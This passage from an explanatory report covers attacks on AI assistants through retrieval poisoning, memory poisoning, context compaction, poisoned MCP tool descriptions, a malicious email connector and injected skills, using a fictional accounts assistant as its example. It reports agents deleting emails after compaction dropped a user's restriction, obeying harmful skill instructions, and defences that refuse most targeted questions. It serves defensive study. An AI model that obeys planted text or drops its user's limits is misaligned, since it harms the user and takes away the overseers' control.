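The 96% in the last row makes the result less surprising. The attacker planted five passages and the system retrieved five, so the model usually received only planted passages. The experiment therefore mostly measured how a model answers when all the passages it receives support the same false claim.

Later work made the attack harder or counted success more strictly. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) limited the attacker to one text per question and still reported better results than earlier methods. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, 2026), a master's thesis, attacked a system that answers questions about UK building rules. An attack counted as successful only if the answer gave the attacker's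 value, omitted the correct one and wasn't a refusal. With five planted passages per question, 33 of 150 attacks succeeded (22%). Even with one planted passage per question, the system had retrieved planted text every time, so almost all of the failures came after retrieval, when the model generated its answer. The thesis covers one system with one model, so it can't show whether newer models in general are harder to mislead.

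### One document among millions

*Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (Chang, Bao and colleagues, January 2026) studied planted instructions instead of planted falsehoods. Earlier tests of indirect prompt injection had mostly skipped the search, for example by having the user ask about the latest email and making that email the malicious one. This had hidden a real obstacle, as Chang and colleagues found that on 11 public document collections, a plain instruction with nothing added never reached the top five results for an ordinary question.

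Their attacker can add one document but cannot see the others, and has no access to the internals of the search system or the language model. The attacker must anticipate the user's question and be able to run text through the embedding model, which for a commercial model can just mean paying for an account. An automated search then finds a short run of words that moves the document's vector towards the question's when placed in front of the instruction. This cost as little as $0.21 per question.

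The collections held between 26,000 and 8.8 million documents. On seven of them, adding five to ten tokens got the planted document into the top five almost every time. On two harder collections, adding about 15 tokens typically worked more than 80% of the time. Success depended on the score of the fifth-best genuine document, the equivalent of the 0.74 in Maria's example, and the size of the collection made no visible difference. A company with several good documents on a topic is therefore harder to attack on that topic than one with a single vague page.

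Chang and colleagues also tried eight embedding models on a collection of financial questions, and larger or newer models gave no protection. But the attack worked much less well when the attacker prepared the document with a different model from the target's. Text prepared with a small Qwen model reached the top five results in only 10% of cases when the target used an OpenAI model. Rewording the user's question before the search reduced the attack's success by less than 10% on most collections, and preparing the document for several wordings at once recovered the difference. The tests covered only systems that search by vectors. Many products also use keyword search or have a second model re-rank the results, and Chang and colleagues acknowledge that either could weaken the attack.

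Getting a planted email retrieved didn't always give the attacker control of the system. In a simulated mailbox, with ten questions, each run five times, the strongest version of the attack got one planted email into the top five results nearly every time. A single agent built on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, then sent a phishing link to all of the user's contacts in 98% of runs, but ran a program that stole login keys in only 2% of them. When several GPT-4o agents divided the work, they ran the program in 80% of runs. Chang and colleagues suspect that the agent that ran the program never saw the email and trusted the program because it came from another agent.

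Some attackers don't have to work to get their text retrieved. Maria asks for Harlow's emails by name, so the assistant will find whatever Harlow has sent.

### False facts and hidden instructions

"The company pays paper suppliers within 7 days" contains no instruction, so a detector that looks for commands should let it through, as should PIPETTE's check for unauthorised goals. The sentence's only fault is that it is false, and a system needs outside evidence to detect that, such as a trusted record or reliable information about the author. *RAGSentinel* (2026) makes the same point about defences that examine only the surface of a text. Attackers write planted documents to be relevant, fluent and plausible, so these defences rely entirely on material the attacker controls.

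In the PoisonedRAG experiments, false statements succeeded more often than instructions on all three collections (97% to 62%, 99% to 93% and 91% to 71%), partly because the search returned the instructions less often. The gap was only six points on the second collection, where both kinds of text nearly always reached the top five results. The experiments also used models from 2024 or earlier, and developers have since trained models to resist instructions in retrieved text. But they can't train models to disregard the facts in that text, because the purpose of retrieval is to supply facts.

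A false fact affects only the answers and actions that depend on it, while an instruction can also start an unrelated task. But for an assistant that pays invoices, a wrong payment date or account number is enough to cause harm.

A misled system does not necessarily sound less sure, either. In He's thesis, planted text lowered accuracy by 21.6 percentage points, but the share of strongly assertive answers fell by only 4.3 points. The thesis also tested invented notices that claimed to amend the building rules. All 18 answers repeated the false notice. Many still gave the correct measurement, so a test that checked only the measurement would have passed them.

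### When the documents are simply wrong

*RAGStress* (Yang, Ma and Du, 2026) measured the effect of bad documents without assuming an attacker. Five models were given 700 multiple-choice questions, first with documents that contained the answer and then with versions that confidently stated a wrong one, as an out-of-date or mistyped page might. In the final test, the document store held twelve damaged versions of every good document. Half asserted a wrong answer, and the rest had typing errors or useless filler.

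| Model | No documents | Good documents | Wrong documents only | Mixed store |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.6% | 99.7% | 74.7% | 95.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86.7% | 99.4% | 52.2% | 82.4% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 77.1% | 99.9% | 50.4% | 91.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 83.1% | 100.0% | 29.9% | 81.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42.3% | 98.6% | 27.2% | 74.7% |

The five models scored almost the same when given good documents. Wrong documents lowered all five scores below what the models got with no documents, though Opus dropped only slightly. A higher score without documents didn't protect a model from wrong ones. Qwen3-32B got more answers right than Opus without documents, but stopped giving most of those answers when the documents were wrong. Documents that were merely unhelpful lowered scores by at most five points on average.

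The results for the mixed store are more encouraging, since most models recovered well when some of the retrieved text was right. But these are academic questions, which the models could often answer from their training. No model learned in training how soon Maria's company pays its suppliers, so the results on questions like hers could well be worse. Another model wrote all of the damaged documents, so we can infer little about any real store from the exact percentages.

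Documents can conflict even when each was correct when written, as with the company's old €5,000 approval limit and its new €2,000 one. Natanzi and Tang list freshness checks among the defences for retrieval, but such a check needs a date, which may appear only on page one and so be missing from later passages once the software splits the document. In the UK, several official editions of a building rule can exist side by side. The system in He's thesis was asked two questions about which edition a value came from, and it didn't name the edition in force either time.

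A delay in copying can have the same effect. *Beyond Similarity Search* (Budigi and Sirigiri, 2026) traces stale answers to the common practice of keeping vectors in a separate database, which lags behind the original records. It proposes keeping both in one database so that a correction takes effect in both at once. This helps when someone has updated a policy, but an outdated policy that nobody deleted can still be retrieved.

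Splitting can also produce a wrong answer from a correct, current document. Suppose a policy reads, "Staff may pay invoices of up to €2,000 without approval," and the next paragraph adds that this doesn't apply to a supplier's first invoice. If the software cuts between the two, a search may return only the first, and the assistant then pays a new supplier €1,900 without asking anyone. Developers can reduce the risk by letting passages overlap or by fetching the passages next to each result, but both methods make the context longer. RAGStress can't measure how common this fault is, because Yang and colleagues stored each of their short documents whole.

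### Who is allowed to read what

Company stores often hold documents that only some employees may see. If salary reviews sit in the same index as the payment policies, a question from Maria about overtime costs may match a colleague's review better than anything else. The search ranks by similarity and returns the review. Arceo and Narsing (2026), in *Securing the Agent*, describe this as a gap between relevance and authorisation. A safe search should return a document d to a user u only if

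sim(q, d) > θ and P(u, d) = permit,

where θ is the minimum score and P is the company's access rule. Ordinary retrieval applies only the first half.

Arceo and Narsing built a store with 100 documents for each of three invented departments and had users ask about the other departments' business. Without an access rule, 98% to 100% of these questions retrieved at least one forbidden passage, but none did with the rule. The rule added about 19 milliseconds to a process that took several seconds. Of 90 prompt injection attempts to retrieve another department's documents, 62% to 80% succeeded without the rule and none with it. Ordinary code enforces the rule, so text in the model's context can't change it.

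The easiest way to add such a check is to search everything and then discard whatever the user may not see. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) rates this as insufficient on its own, because one failure in the filter puts the forbidden text straight into the context. Filtering after the search can also leave the user with almost no results. In a test by Arceo and Narsing, the system fetched five times as many candidates as it needed before filtering. In a store of 100 passages, it still found everything it should have. In a store of 50,000, nothing leaked, but the system found only 0.2% of what it should have, because other departments' passages had taken nearly all the candidate places.

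Late filtering can also leak information. Some keyword search engines calculate their scores from statistics about the entire collection, including documents the user isn't allowed to open. *Plaintext Recovery Against Post-Filtering Access Control* (2026) shows that an attacker can learn about restricted text from the scores alone in Elasticsearch and OpenSearch, two widely used engines.

Checking permissions before or during scoring avoids both problems but takes more upkeep, because every passage needs an accurate label and a change in the access rules may mean relabelling all of them. Separate indexes for separate groups are safer still, but require duplicates of anything that two groups share. These controls can slow searches only slightly, or even speed them up. According to *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of research on protecting retrieval systems, Budigi and Sirigiri's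 database rules reduced leakage between customers from 0.2% to zero over 1,000 queries. Budigi and Sirigiri also report that searches restricted to one customer took 74% less time than searches in the conventional arrangement they used for comparison.

A permission check determines only whether Maria may read a passage, not whether the passage is true. She may read everything suppliers send, so the planted sentence about 7 days passes the check.

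### Restricting who can write

A source allowlist addresses that problem more directly. The company keeps a list of approved documents, and the application withholds passages that come from any other document, so the system doesn't have to judge whether a passage is true. A thesis by He tested a list containing a digital fingerprint of each official document. In the main configuration, the list caused no measurable loss of accuracy on ordinary questions, though a variant lost 32 points.

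The test showed that text from documents left off the list could still reach the model. LightRAG, the software in the thesis, stores passages and also uses a model to extract a network of the things that the documents mention, with a short description of each. It adds some of these descriptions to the context. The descriptions had no record of their source, so the filter couldn't remove them. When He left a genuine amendment off the list, its wording still reached the model in 14 of the 16 cases where this could be measured. Planted text also reached the model through the descriptions. The thesis therefore recommends applying the list before indexing, so that the software never summarises or describes an unapproved document.

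An allowlist suits the policy store, where a few people can approve every document, but not Maria's mailbox, where the assistant is there to read messages from outsiders. Someone also has to keep the list up to date, or it will block the new policy and still allow the old one. Approved authors can also make mistakes.

The thesis paired the list with two other layers of defence, one of which used a model to check each sentence of the answer against the evidence it cited. Configurations with this layer met the thesis's target for a low attack success rate, but they did so by refusing to answer 69% to 80% of the questions that the attacker had targeted. They also lost up to 74 percentage points of accuracy on ordinary questions. In the main experiment, the checker never identified a contradiction and only reported that it couldn't confirm the answer. The attack success rate is hard to interpret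 without the number of refusals, because a system that refuses every question has a rate of zero.

### Comparing passages with each other

If a system must accept documents from outsiders, it can compare the retrieved passages with each other and distrust suspicious ones. Some methods look for clusters of unusually similar passages or for contradictions. RobustRAG has the model answer from each piece of evidence separately and then combines the answers, so that one planted passage can't dominate the result.

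Checking passages one at a time can reduce the number of correct answers. *TRIS* (2026), which proposes a rival method, tested RobustRAG on HotpotQA, a set of questions that often need facts from two documents. Attacks succeeded 87% of the time with no defence and 1% of the time with RobustRAG, but RobustRAG answered only 5% of the questions correctly. A plausible reason is that it separates facts that must be combined to answer these questions. *TRIS* notes that a less aggressive setting would give a different balance between security and accuracy. The method *TRIS* proposes let through 14% of attacks on the same questions. Checking passages individually also takes more computing power. A similar check in *RAGuard* (2026) needs six additional model calls per question when k = 5.

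Attackers can also prepare for defences that compare retrieved passages. In *Divide and Doubt*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) planted sets of passages that support the same false answer in different styles and with different reasons, so that they don't form a tight cluster. One more passage casts doubt on the evidence for the correct answer. Across two question sets, three models and eight defences, the attack did at least as well as earlier attacks in most cases, and its advantage was largest against defences that look for clusters or conflicts. The attack used no feedback from the defences, so an attacker who could see the results might do better.

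All of these methods need the correct passage to be among the k that the search returns. In Maria's example, it had dropped to fourth place, and the three passages in the context didn't contradict each other. Comparing passages can also fail without an attacker. If three departments have each saved a copy of the old payment policy, most of the passages will support the €5,000 limit.

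## Memory and other context that persists between sessions

When Maria closes the accounts assistant on Friday and opens it again on Monday, the model has learned nothing from Friday's work, because using a model doesn't change its weights. Anything it seems to remember is text that the application saved and put back into the context.

### What carries over

| Saved text | Who writes it | When the model reads it again | Whether the user can see it |
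|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation history | The user, the model and the tools it calls | At every step while it still fits, and when the user reopens the conversation | The messages, but often not the full tool results |
| Summary of a long session | A model, usually the one doing the work | At every step after the summary replaces the history | Varies by product, and few users have a reason to look |
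| Saved memories | The model, or separate software that processes the conversation | In later sessions | Often, on a settings page |
| Project and configuration files | Developers, colleagues and sometimes the agent | Usually at the start of each session | Yes, if they open the file |

The summaries come from a process called compaction. When the context is nearly full, typically at 90% to 95% of the model's limit, the application prompts a model to summarise the work so far. It then discards the history and continues from the summary.

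Products differ in how they save memories and bring them into later conversations. According to *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026), ChatGPT's model uses a tool to save memories, and the application places all of them in the context of later conversations. With Mem0, a widely used memory product, a separate program extracts memories from the conversation, and a search later selects those that resemble the user's request.

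Project files are the easiest of the four to inspect, and a shared project often has a record of who changed each line. But one bad edit can affect every colleague whose agent loads the file.

Under the vendor documents that Damianakis and Psounis compare, automatically extracted memories have no authority, the same as web pages. This rule is hard for a model to apply because a memory such as "Maria prefers payments to go out on Fridays" looks like something Maria asked for, even if it came from someone else.

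### How a memory gets poisoned

Memory poisoning means getting false or hostile text into a system's saved memory. Suppose Harlow Paper writes in an email that Maria likes its invoices paid on the day they arrive. Maria's assistant reads the email while checking the March invoice, and at the end of the session it saves "Maria prefers to pay Harlow Paper on receipt." In May, Maria asks it to schedule the week's payments. The application adds the saved sentence to the context, and the assistant pays Harlow immediately because it treats the sentence as Maria's own preference.

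By May, the email is no longer in the context, so the model can't compare the memory with it. A detector that screens incoming email won't catch the sentence, because it now comes from the company's own memory store. The rewriting has also turned an outsider's claim about Maria into a plain statement about her, in the same form as the true one about Fridays. Unless the software saved a reference to the email, nothing in the memory shows that the claim came from Harlow.

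*The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) compares prompt injection to malware and classifies memory poisoning as the persistence stage, which keeps an attack going after initial access.

### Two experiments from 2026

Pulipaka and colleagues assumed an attacker who can alter one document that the user shares with an assistant. The attacker can't see or edit the memory store and takes no part in later conversations. The researchers used language models to develop a reusable template that could carry any false memory, and tested it on 700 pairs of documents and false memories. Of these memories, 500 concerned the user's preferences or the assistant's behaviour, and 200 concerned actions, such as where to upload files.

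The first two columns of figures show how often each model saved the false memory with its own memory tool. The last column shows how often a false memory, once retrieved, affected an agent's actions. To test this, the researchers put false memories about actions into a store with genuine ones and gave agents related tasks in new sessions.

| Model | Saved, behaviour | Saved, actions | Acted on later |
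|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 97.0% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 91.5% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 6.5% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 67.0% | 89% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 81.0% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2% | 88.5% | 80% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely saved false memories about actions, but it acted on most of those it found in memory. Both models' rates for behaviour fell when a separate program wrote the memories, from 99.8% to 75.0% for GPT-5.5 and from 64.2% to 13.6% for Claude.

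Across all the stages combined, and with a separate model choosing which memories to retrieve, attacks aimed at actions succeeded in 3% to 66% of related tasks, depending on the model, and in at most 5% of unrelated tasks. A false memory about Harlow's invoices is therefore unlikely to have much effect until Maria asks about payments.

*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) compared five memory systems over long sequences of tasks. Its attacker acts only once, by adding text to one tool result. An earlier attack, *Zombie Agents*, needed the same text to be stored hundreds of times. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) calls this unrealistic because simple deduplication would stop it.

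The table covers 93 sequences of 3 to 35 sessions, run with GPT-5.6 Luna. An attack counts as successful if the agent pursued the attacker's goal in at least one session after the one with the planted text. For the last column, a language model used feedback from practice runs to rewrite the planted text for each memory system.

| Memory system | Planted text saved | Retrieved in later sessions | Attack succeeded, original text | Attack succeeded, improved text |
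|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9% | 89.8% | 45.7% | 71.0% |
| Graphiti | 98.4% | 33.4% | 24.7% | 30.1% |
| Letta | 98.9% | 64.9% | 16.7% | 50.5% |
| Mem0 | 60.8% | 56.7% | 14.5% | 39.8% |
| Memora | 97.9% | 86.2% | 38.7% | 66.7% |

The second, third and fourth columns refer to the original text. Four of the systems saved the planted text almost every time, so most of the difference between them arose later. In one run the researchers inspected, Graphiti had stored the planted text word for word, but its search returned only short facts that did not include it.

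These success rates are for whole sequences, so the attack had many chances to succeed. With the original text, the agent pursued the attacker's goal in only 8% to 21% of individual later sessions.

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) argues that saving and retrieving more makes an agent both more capable and easier to poison. The result of one MemoryDojo test is consistent with this. The researchers filled each memory system with about 50 ordinary conversations, then tested how well it recalled them. A-MEM and Memora answered the most questions correctly (77% and 75%), and attacks also succeeded most often against them (in 31% and 45% of runs).

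### False memories in ChatGPT

In 2024, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported to OpenAI that outside content could plant false memories in ChatGPT. OpenAI closed the report, treating the problem as a safety issue rather than a security vulnerability. Rehberger then demonstrated a planted memory that made the ChatGPT app for macOS send the user's messages and ChatGPT's replies to his server, in that conversation and later ones. OpenAI responded by blocking this way of sending data out, but outside content could still create memories.

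The underlying weakness was still there in 2026. Pulipaka and colleagues took attacks that had worked in their experiments and tried them by hand on public websites. ChatGPT and Claude each saved the false memory in 24 of 25 attempts, and Kimi did so in 22 of 25. Because the attacks were chosen for having already worked, these results show that attacks that succeed in the laboratory can also succeed on real products, but they don't estimate how often a new attack would succeed.

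### Restrictions that disappear

Suppose Maria tells the assistant, "Don't pay Harlow until I've checked the delivery," and then works with it for hours. If the next summary lists the Harlow invoice as unpaid and omits her condition, the assistant may pay it.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, tested a similar case after reports of an agent deleting someone's emails. They asked an agent running on gpt-oss-120b to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until told. In 100 sessions, it deleted nothing before compaction. After compaction, they told it to continue, without authorising any deletions, and it deleted emails in 30 of the sessions. In 28 of those 30, the summary produced by compaction had left out the restriction. Repeating the restriction after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions to 13.

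*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) examined 44 real coding sessions in which users gave 269 requirements before a model summarized the session. The summaries kept 81% of the requirements. They lost 6% of those about what to build, 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. Salle and colleagues suspect that a model writing a summary focuses on what it needs to continue the task, and it can continue without knowing what it must not do.

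Wang and colleagues found much heavier losses. In their main tests, which placed restrictions in long conversations, summaries and other shortening methods kept only 17% of the restrictions on average. These restrictions often had little to do with the surrounding text, which may have made them easy to drop. But no method kept more than 28.6% of a further 126 restrictions from real software projects, so the choice of model probably matters too, as most of those tested were small or open.

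Losses also build up, because each new summary starts from the previous one. In one of Salle and colleagues' tests, the task came with three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary omitted 0.9 of them and the tenth omitted 1.9, even though the application had instructed the model to preserve constraints.

Where a rule is stored strongly affects whether an agent still follows it after compaction. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) gave agents a rule, compacted the context and then asked for something the rule forbade. Across seven models, violations rose from 0% to 30%. In a smaller test, violations did not increase when the rule was in the system prompt, which many applications carry over unchanged, but rose by 50 percentage points when it was in a user's message. The €5,000 limit in the assistant's system prompt should therefore survive, while Maria's condition about the delivery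 might not.

Chen also found that company-specific rules were affected much more than general safety rules, which models often follow without being told. The 30% figure depends on how short the summaries are. In a separate test, violations rose from 7% to 28% when the summary limit was cut from 300 words to 15.

### Remarks that become facts

Summarising can also make a claim sound more certain than it was. Maria might say, "Someone mentioned that Harlow has moved to 14-day terms," and the software might save "Harlow's payment terms are 14 days."

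Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, observed this in two memory products, Mem0 and LangMem. In all ten test cases, both products rewrote a casual remark as a firm statement that a user called Alice had become an administrator. An agent that controlled access then treated the statement as true. The confidence of a statement's wording affected the agent's decisions more than its source did. Most models ignored or heavily discounted "Alice is probably an admin", but adding "a user states" to a confident version usually made no difference.

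A remark that was true when someone made it can cause the same problem once it is out of date. Kwon wrote conversations in which Alice was an administrator and later lost that role. When the conversation mentioned the change, both products updated the memory and the agent made no mistakes. When the change happened outside the conversation, the old statement stayed in memory with nothing to show its age, and the agent wrongly approved 69% of requests with Mem0 and 75% with LangMem. Kwon tested only 16 requests for each product and designed most of them to exceed Alice's real permissions.

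In *When Memory Becomes Authority*, Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test of whether saved memories preserve the difference between what a user said and what came from elsewhere. They wrote 350 pairs of conversations. In one conversation of each pair, the user stated a fact or decision. In the other, a tool or the assistant made the same statement, and the user never adopted it. They tested seven ways of writing memories with each of seven models. In 48 of the 49 combinations, at least some unadopted statements became memories that seemed to have the user's authority. The remaining combination saved none of the unadopted statements.

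On average, the memory systems gave 17.8% of the unadopted statements authority they shouldn't have had. They discarded most of the others, so about two-thirds of the statements they saved had this undue authority. When Zhan and colleagues gave agents such memories directly, the agents took the forbidden action in 50.3% of cases on average.

### Asking before saving

An application could ask Maria to approve each memory. She might well reject "Maria prefers to pay Harlow Paper on receipt", particularly if the request showed the sentence from Harlow's email next to it. Without the source, she would have to remember whether she had ever said that. People also tend to approve frequent requests without reading them, and her approval doesn't help when a fact is true at the time but later becomes false.

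The application can instead tell the model not to save memories from outside content. Pulipaka and colleagues found that a simple instruction barely helped GPT-5.5, which still saved 94.6% of the false memories about behaviour. An optimised instruction reduced this rate to 1.2%, but it rose to 15.2% when the attacker adapted to the instruction. For Kimi K2.6, the same adaptation raised the rate from 6.2% to 64.6%.

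### Keeping restrictions and sources

Restrictions are easier to protect. Wang and colleagues extracted them from the conversation in a separate step and added them to the summary, which preserved over 90% of them. Chen's version reinserts the rules after every compaction, using about 47 tokens, and brought violations back to 0% in the main tests. But the software must first identify which sentences are genuine restrictions. If it mistakenly extracts one from Harlow's email, it will preserve that one too.

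Labels that record the source of each memory have produced mixed results. In Kwon's tests with Mem0, agents granted 72% of requests on the basis of a false memory. Marking the memory "unverified" lowered this to 28–52%, depending on the model. A stronger warning not to trust the memory stopped the wrong approvals, but when the memory was correct, it made agents refer every request to a person.

Zhan and colleagues had more success with labels that specify what a memory may authorise. Their system found the message that best supported each memory, then labelled the memory according to whether that message came from the user, the assistant or a tool. Unauthorised actions fell from 16.9% to 0.0%, while success on legitimate tasks stayed at about 40%. The researchers chose the model that would use the labels because it had performed well in a preliminary test, so other models may do worse. Like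 role labels, these labels could also wrongly identify pasted text as the user's own.

The most effective remedy Kwon tested was giving agents a reliable staff directory to compare with the memory. With the directory, all three models made the right decision every time.

### Expiry and deletion

An expiry date limits how long a false memory can do harm. The harm can also decline without one, as newer memories compete for retrieval. In the longest MemoryDojo sequences, attacks became less frequent over time in four of the five systems. In Letta, which keeps some memories permanently in the context, they still occurred in about 15% of sessions after more than 30 sessions. Expiry also removes useful memories, and it doesn't stop the assistant from using a false one before it expires.

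Deleting Harlow's email doesn't delete the sentence about Maria's preferences, because the memory store keeps it as separate text. The assistant may also have made copies. For example, if it pays Harlow early because of the memory, it may save a new note that it paid Harlow on receipt, as Maria prefers. If memories expired after a fixed time, this note would outlast the original because it has a later date.

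Yang and colleagues found such copies in all five systems. With A-MEM and the improved attack text, 63% of the later sessions that retrieved planted material received at least one copy. In 13%, copies were the only source, so deleting the original entry would not have protected those sessions.

To remove everything derived from an email, the software needs a record linking each memory to its sources, including earlier memories. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) recommends creating this record when the system saves the memory, since a later check without it can examine only the memory's wording. Every later step must also preserve the record. In a working system described in *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026), the step that merged similar memories silently discarded some of this information. The developers now run an automatic test to catch such losses.

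## External tools as inputs and as powers

A false memory about Harlow's payment terms can cost the company money only because the assistant has a tool that pays invoices. The tool also adds text to the context. The model reads the tool's description before deciding whether to use it, and its result afterwards.

### One tool call from start to finish

Suppose a fictional outside firm, PayBridge, supplies the payment function through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic developed. The assistant's application connects to a program that PayBridge runs, called an MCP server. All MCP servers use the same message format, so the developer doesn't have to write separate code for each supplier's tools.

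Before the model can use the tool, the application asks the server what tools it has. The server replies with a definition of each one, in the format set out in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the current specification:

```json
{
  "name": "pay_invoice",
  "description": "Pay a supplier's invoice from the company account.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
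      "supplier": { "type": "string" },
      "account": { "type": "string" },
      "amount": { "type": "number" },
      "note": { "type": "string" }
    }
  }
}
```

The application puts this definition into the context. When Maria asks the assistant to pay Harlow, the model generates the name of the tool and a value for each of the four arguments. No money has moved yet, because the model has only produced text, which the application can still reject, change or show to Maria.

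If the application sends the request, the server runs ordinary code. To make the payment, that code needs a credential, such as an access token that the bank accepts as proof of permission. The server then returns a result, which the application adds to the context before running the model again.

| Step | What moves | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| The application lists the tools | Descriptions, from the server into the context | A description can contain instructions |
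| The model fills in the arguments | Information, from the context to the server | The arguments can reveal private information |
| The server carries out the request | A command, from the server to the bank, with a credential | The credential's permissions determine how much harm a bad request can do |
| The application adds the result | Text, from the server into the context | The result can contain untrusted content |

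The specification recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call, and that the application show the user the arguments before making the call. Neither is required, and the protocol doesn't prescribe any particular interface.

### Poisoned descriptions

In tool poisoning, an attacker puts instructions for the model in a tool's description, which can change how the model uses other tools. Suppose the company also installs a currency converter whose description includes a request to copy the full text of every invoice into the payment tool's note field. The model may do this without ever using the converter, because the descriptions of all the tools are in its context.

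MCP also lets a tool's author add annotations, such as a statement that the tool only reads data. An application could use these to decide when to ask Maria for confirmation. But a dishonest author can label a destructive tool as read-only, so the specification requires applications to distrust annotations unless they come from a trusted server. If a tool has no annotations, applications should assume it may be destructive. The Model Context Protocol (2026) blog acknowledges that many servers don't provide annotations and that applications vary in how strictly they apply this rule.

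Names are no more reliable, because two servers can each offer a tool called `search`, and according to the specification, server names may not be unique either. An attacker could give a tool the same name as one the company already uses.

A tool description that was harmless when the company approved it can later change. Under the specification, a server may change its list of tools and should notify the application when it does. A malicious server can skip the notification and send the new description the next time the application requests the list. Unless the application compares the new description with the old one, the new instructions enter the context under the earlier approval.

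### A connector that copied every email

An attacker can also change a tool's code without changing its description. This happened in September 2025 with postmark-mcp, a package that let AI assistants send email through the Postmark service. Koi, a security company that sells protection against malicious packages, reported that the publisher had copied Postmark's official code and released it under the same name on npm, a public software library. The first 15 versions worked as advertised. Version 1.0.16 added one line that made the publisher's address a hidden recipient of every email.

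Koi's automated monitoring flagged the change in behaviour, and its researchers then found the line. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* says the publisher released the altered version on 17 September. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails* dates Koi's report to 25 September. The publisher removed the package from npm after Koi contacted him, but this didn't affect copies already installed.

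The number of people exposed is unknown. Koi counted 1,500 downloads a week, guessed that 20% were in active use, and so estimated that about 300 organisations were affected. It then assumed that each organisation sent 10 to 50 emails a day, which gives 3,000 to 15,000 copied emails a day. ThaiCERT reports just over 1,643 downloads in total before the removal, which is little more than one week's downloads at Koi's rate. That total may include the clean versions, and one organisation can download a package many times.

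Training the model to resist prompt injection would not have helped, because the server added the extra address after the model had called the tool. The tool's description was accurate, the model filled in the correct recipient, and the tool reported that it had sent the email. Even a user who checked the arguments before each call would have seen nothing wrong.

Catalogues of MCP servers offer little protection. Xakep's *В MCP нашли критическую уязвимость, но в Anthropic называю ее «ожидаемым поведением»* (2026) reports that the security company OX submitted a harmless test package to 11 marketplaces, and nine accepted it. The Hacker News' *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026) covers a later OX study of 15,465 listed servers, which found no vetting by the marketplaces. Some entries pointed to expired domains, and anyone who registers one of these could answer requests meant for the original server.

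### Installed skills

A skill is a folder of instructions an agent can follow to do a particular kind of work, such as making presentations. It may also include scripts for the agent to run. The application puts the skill's name and a short description in the system prompt, and the agent opens the full instructions when it judges them relevant. Many people install skills written by strangers and never read them.

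*SKILL-INJECT* (Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when one of these skills contains a harmful instruction. Defences that stop a model from obeying instructions in data don't help here, because the whole file consists of instructions and the user wants the agent to follow them.

The benchmark has 23 skills and 202 combinations of a task and an injected instruction. In 76 of them, the instruction is one an agent should never follow, such as deleting every file. In the other 126, it could be legitimate in some companies, such as backing up each finished document to an outside server. Schmotz and colleagues list 12 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, each run in its maker's own coding agent.

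When no policy covered such actions, agents followed the second kind of instruction in between 41.0% (Claude Haiku 4.5) and 79.0% (Gemini 3 Flash) of cases. These figures are hard to interpret as failures, because an agent with no reason to think a backup is forbidden might reasonably make one.

The results for plainly harmful instructions are easier to judge. The table's middle column covers 82 single attempts per model. For the last column, the researchers put each of 36 instructions at five places in the skill and counted an instruction as successful if it worked at least once.

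| Model | Harmful instruction followed, one attempt | Followed at least once in five positions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | 68.3% | 75.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62.2% | 72.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46.3% | 66.7% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 42.7% | 61.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 42.7% | 63.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 18.3% | 38.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.9% | 19.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.5% | 8.3% |

The two columns use different sets of instructions and different judges, so small differences between them mean little. All of these models have successors, and current ones may do better. But the researchers used simple attacks, and a real attacker could tailor the wording to one agent.

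Attacks worked more often when the harmful step was in a script that came with the skill. The success rate rose from 53.8% to 71.8% for the ambiguous instructions and from 53.7% to 62.8% for the plainly harmful ones. The agent often ran the script without reading it.

A warning in the system prompt helped, but an attacker could undo most of the benefit. Across three models, a policy that forbade the action lowered the rate for ambiguous instructions from 46.8% to 26.1%. The rate with the warning rose back to 43.7% when the attacker also controlled one sentence of the skill's short description, which is in the system prompt alongside the company's policy.

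Schmotz and colleagues also asked models to screen skills before installation. The models approved 88% to 99% of clean skills and rejected most of the injected ones. But most models also rejected skills whose extra instruction the company's policy expressly allowed, so a company that relied on this check would lose some of its own working procedures.

### Private information in the arguments

Suppose Maria asks the assistant to order a new chair for a colleague. The assistant has read an email that mentions the colleague's back injury, and the order form has a comments field. If the assistant mentions the injury there, it discloses private information to an outside firm, even though the order is correct and nobody attacked the system. Maria may never find out, because many applications show the user only a short confirmation.

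Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *The Claws in Plain Sight*, describe this as a gap between access and authorisation. The assistant may have good reason to read a piece of information without having permission to send it anywhere. Whether it may do so depends on

allow(source, value, purpose, recipient, field),

which is a much finer question than whether the assistant may use the order form at all.

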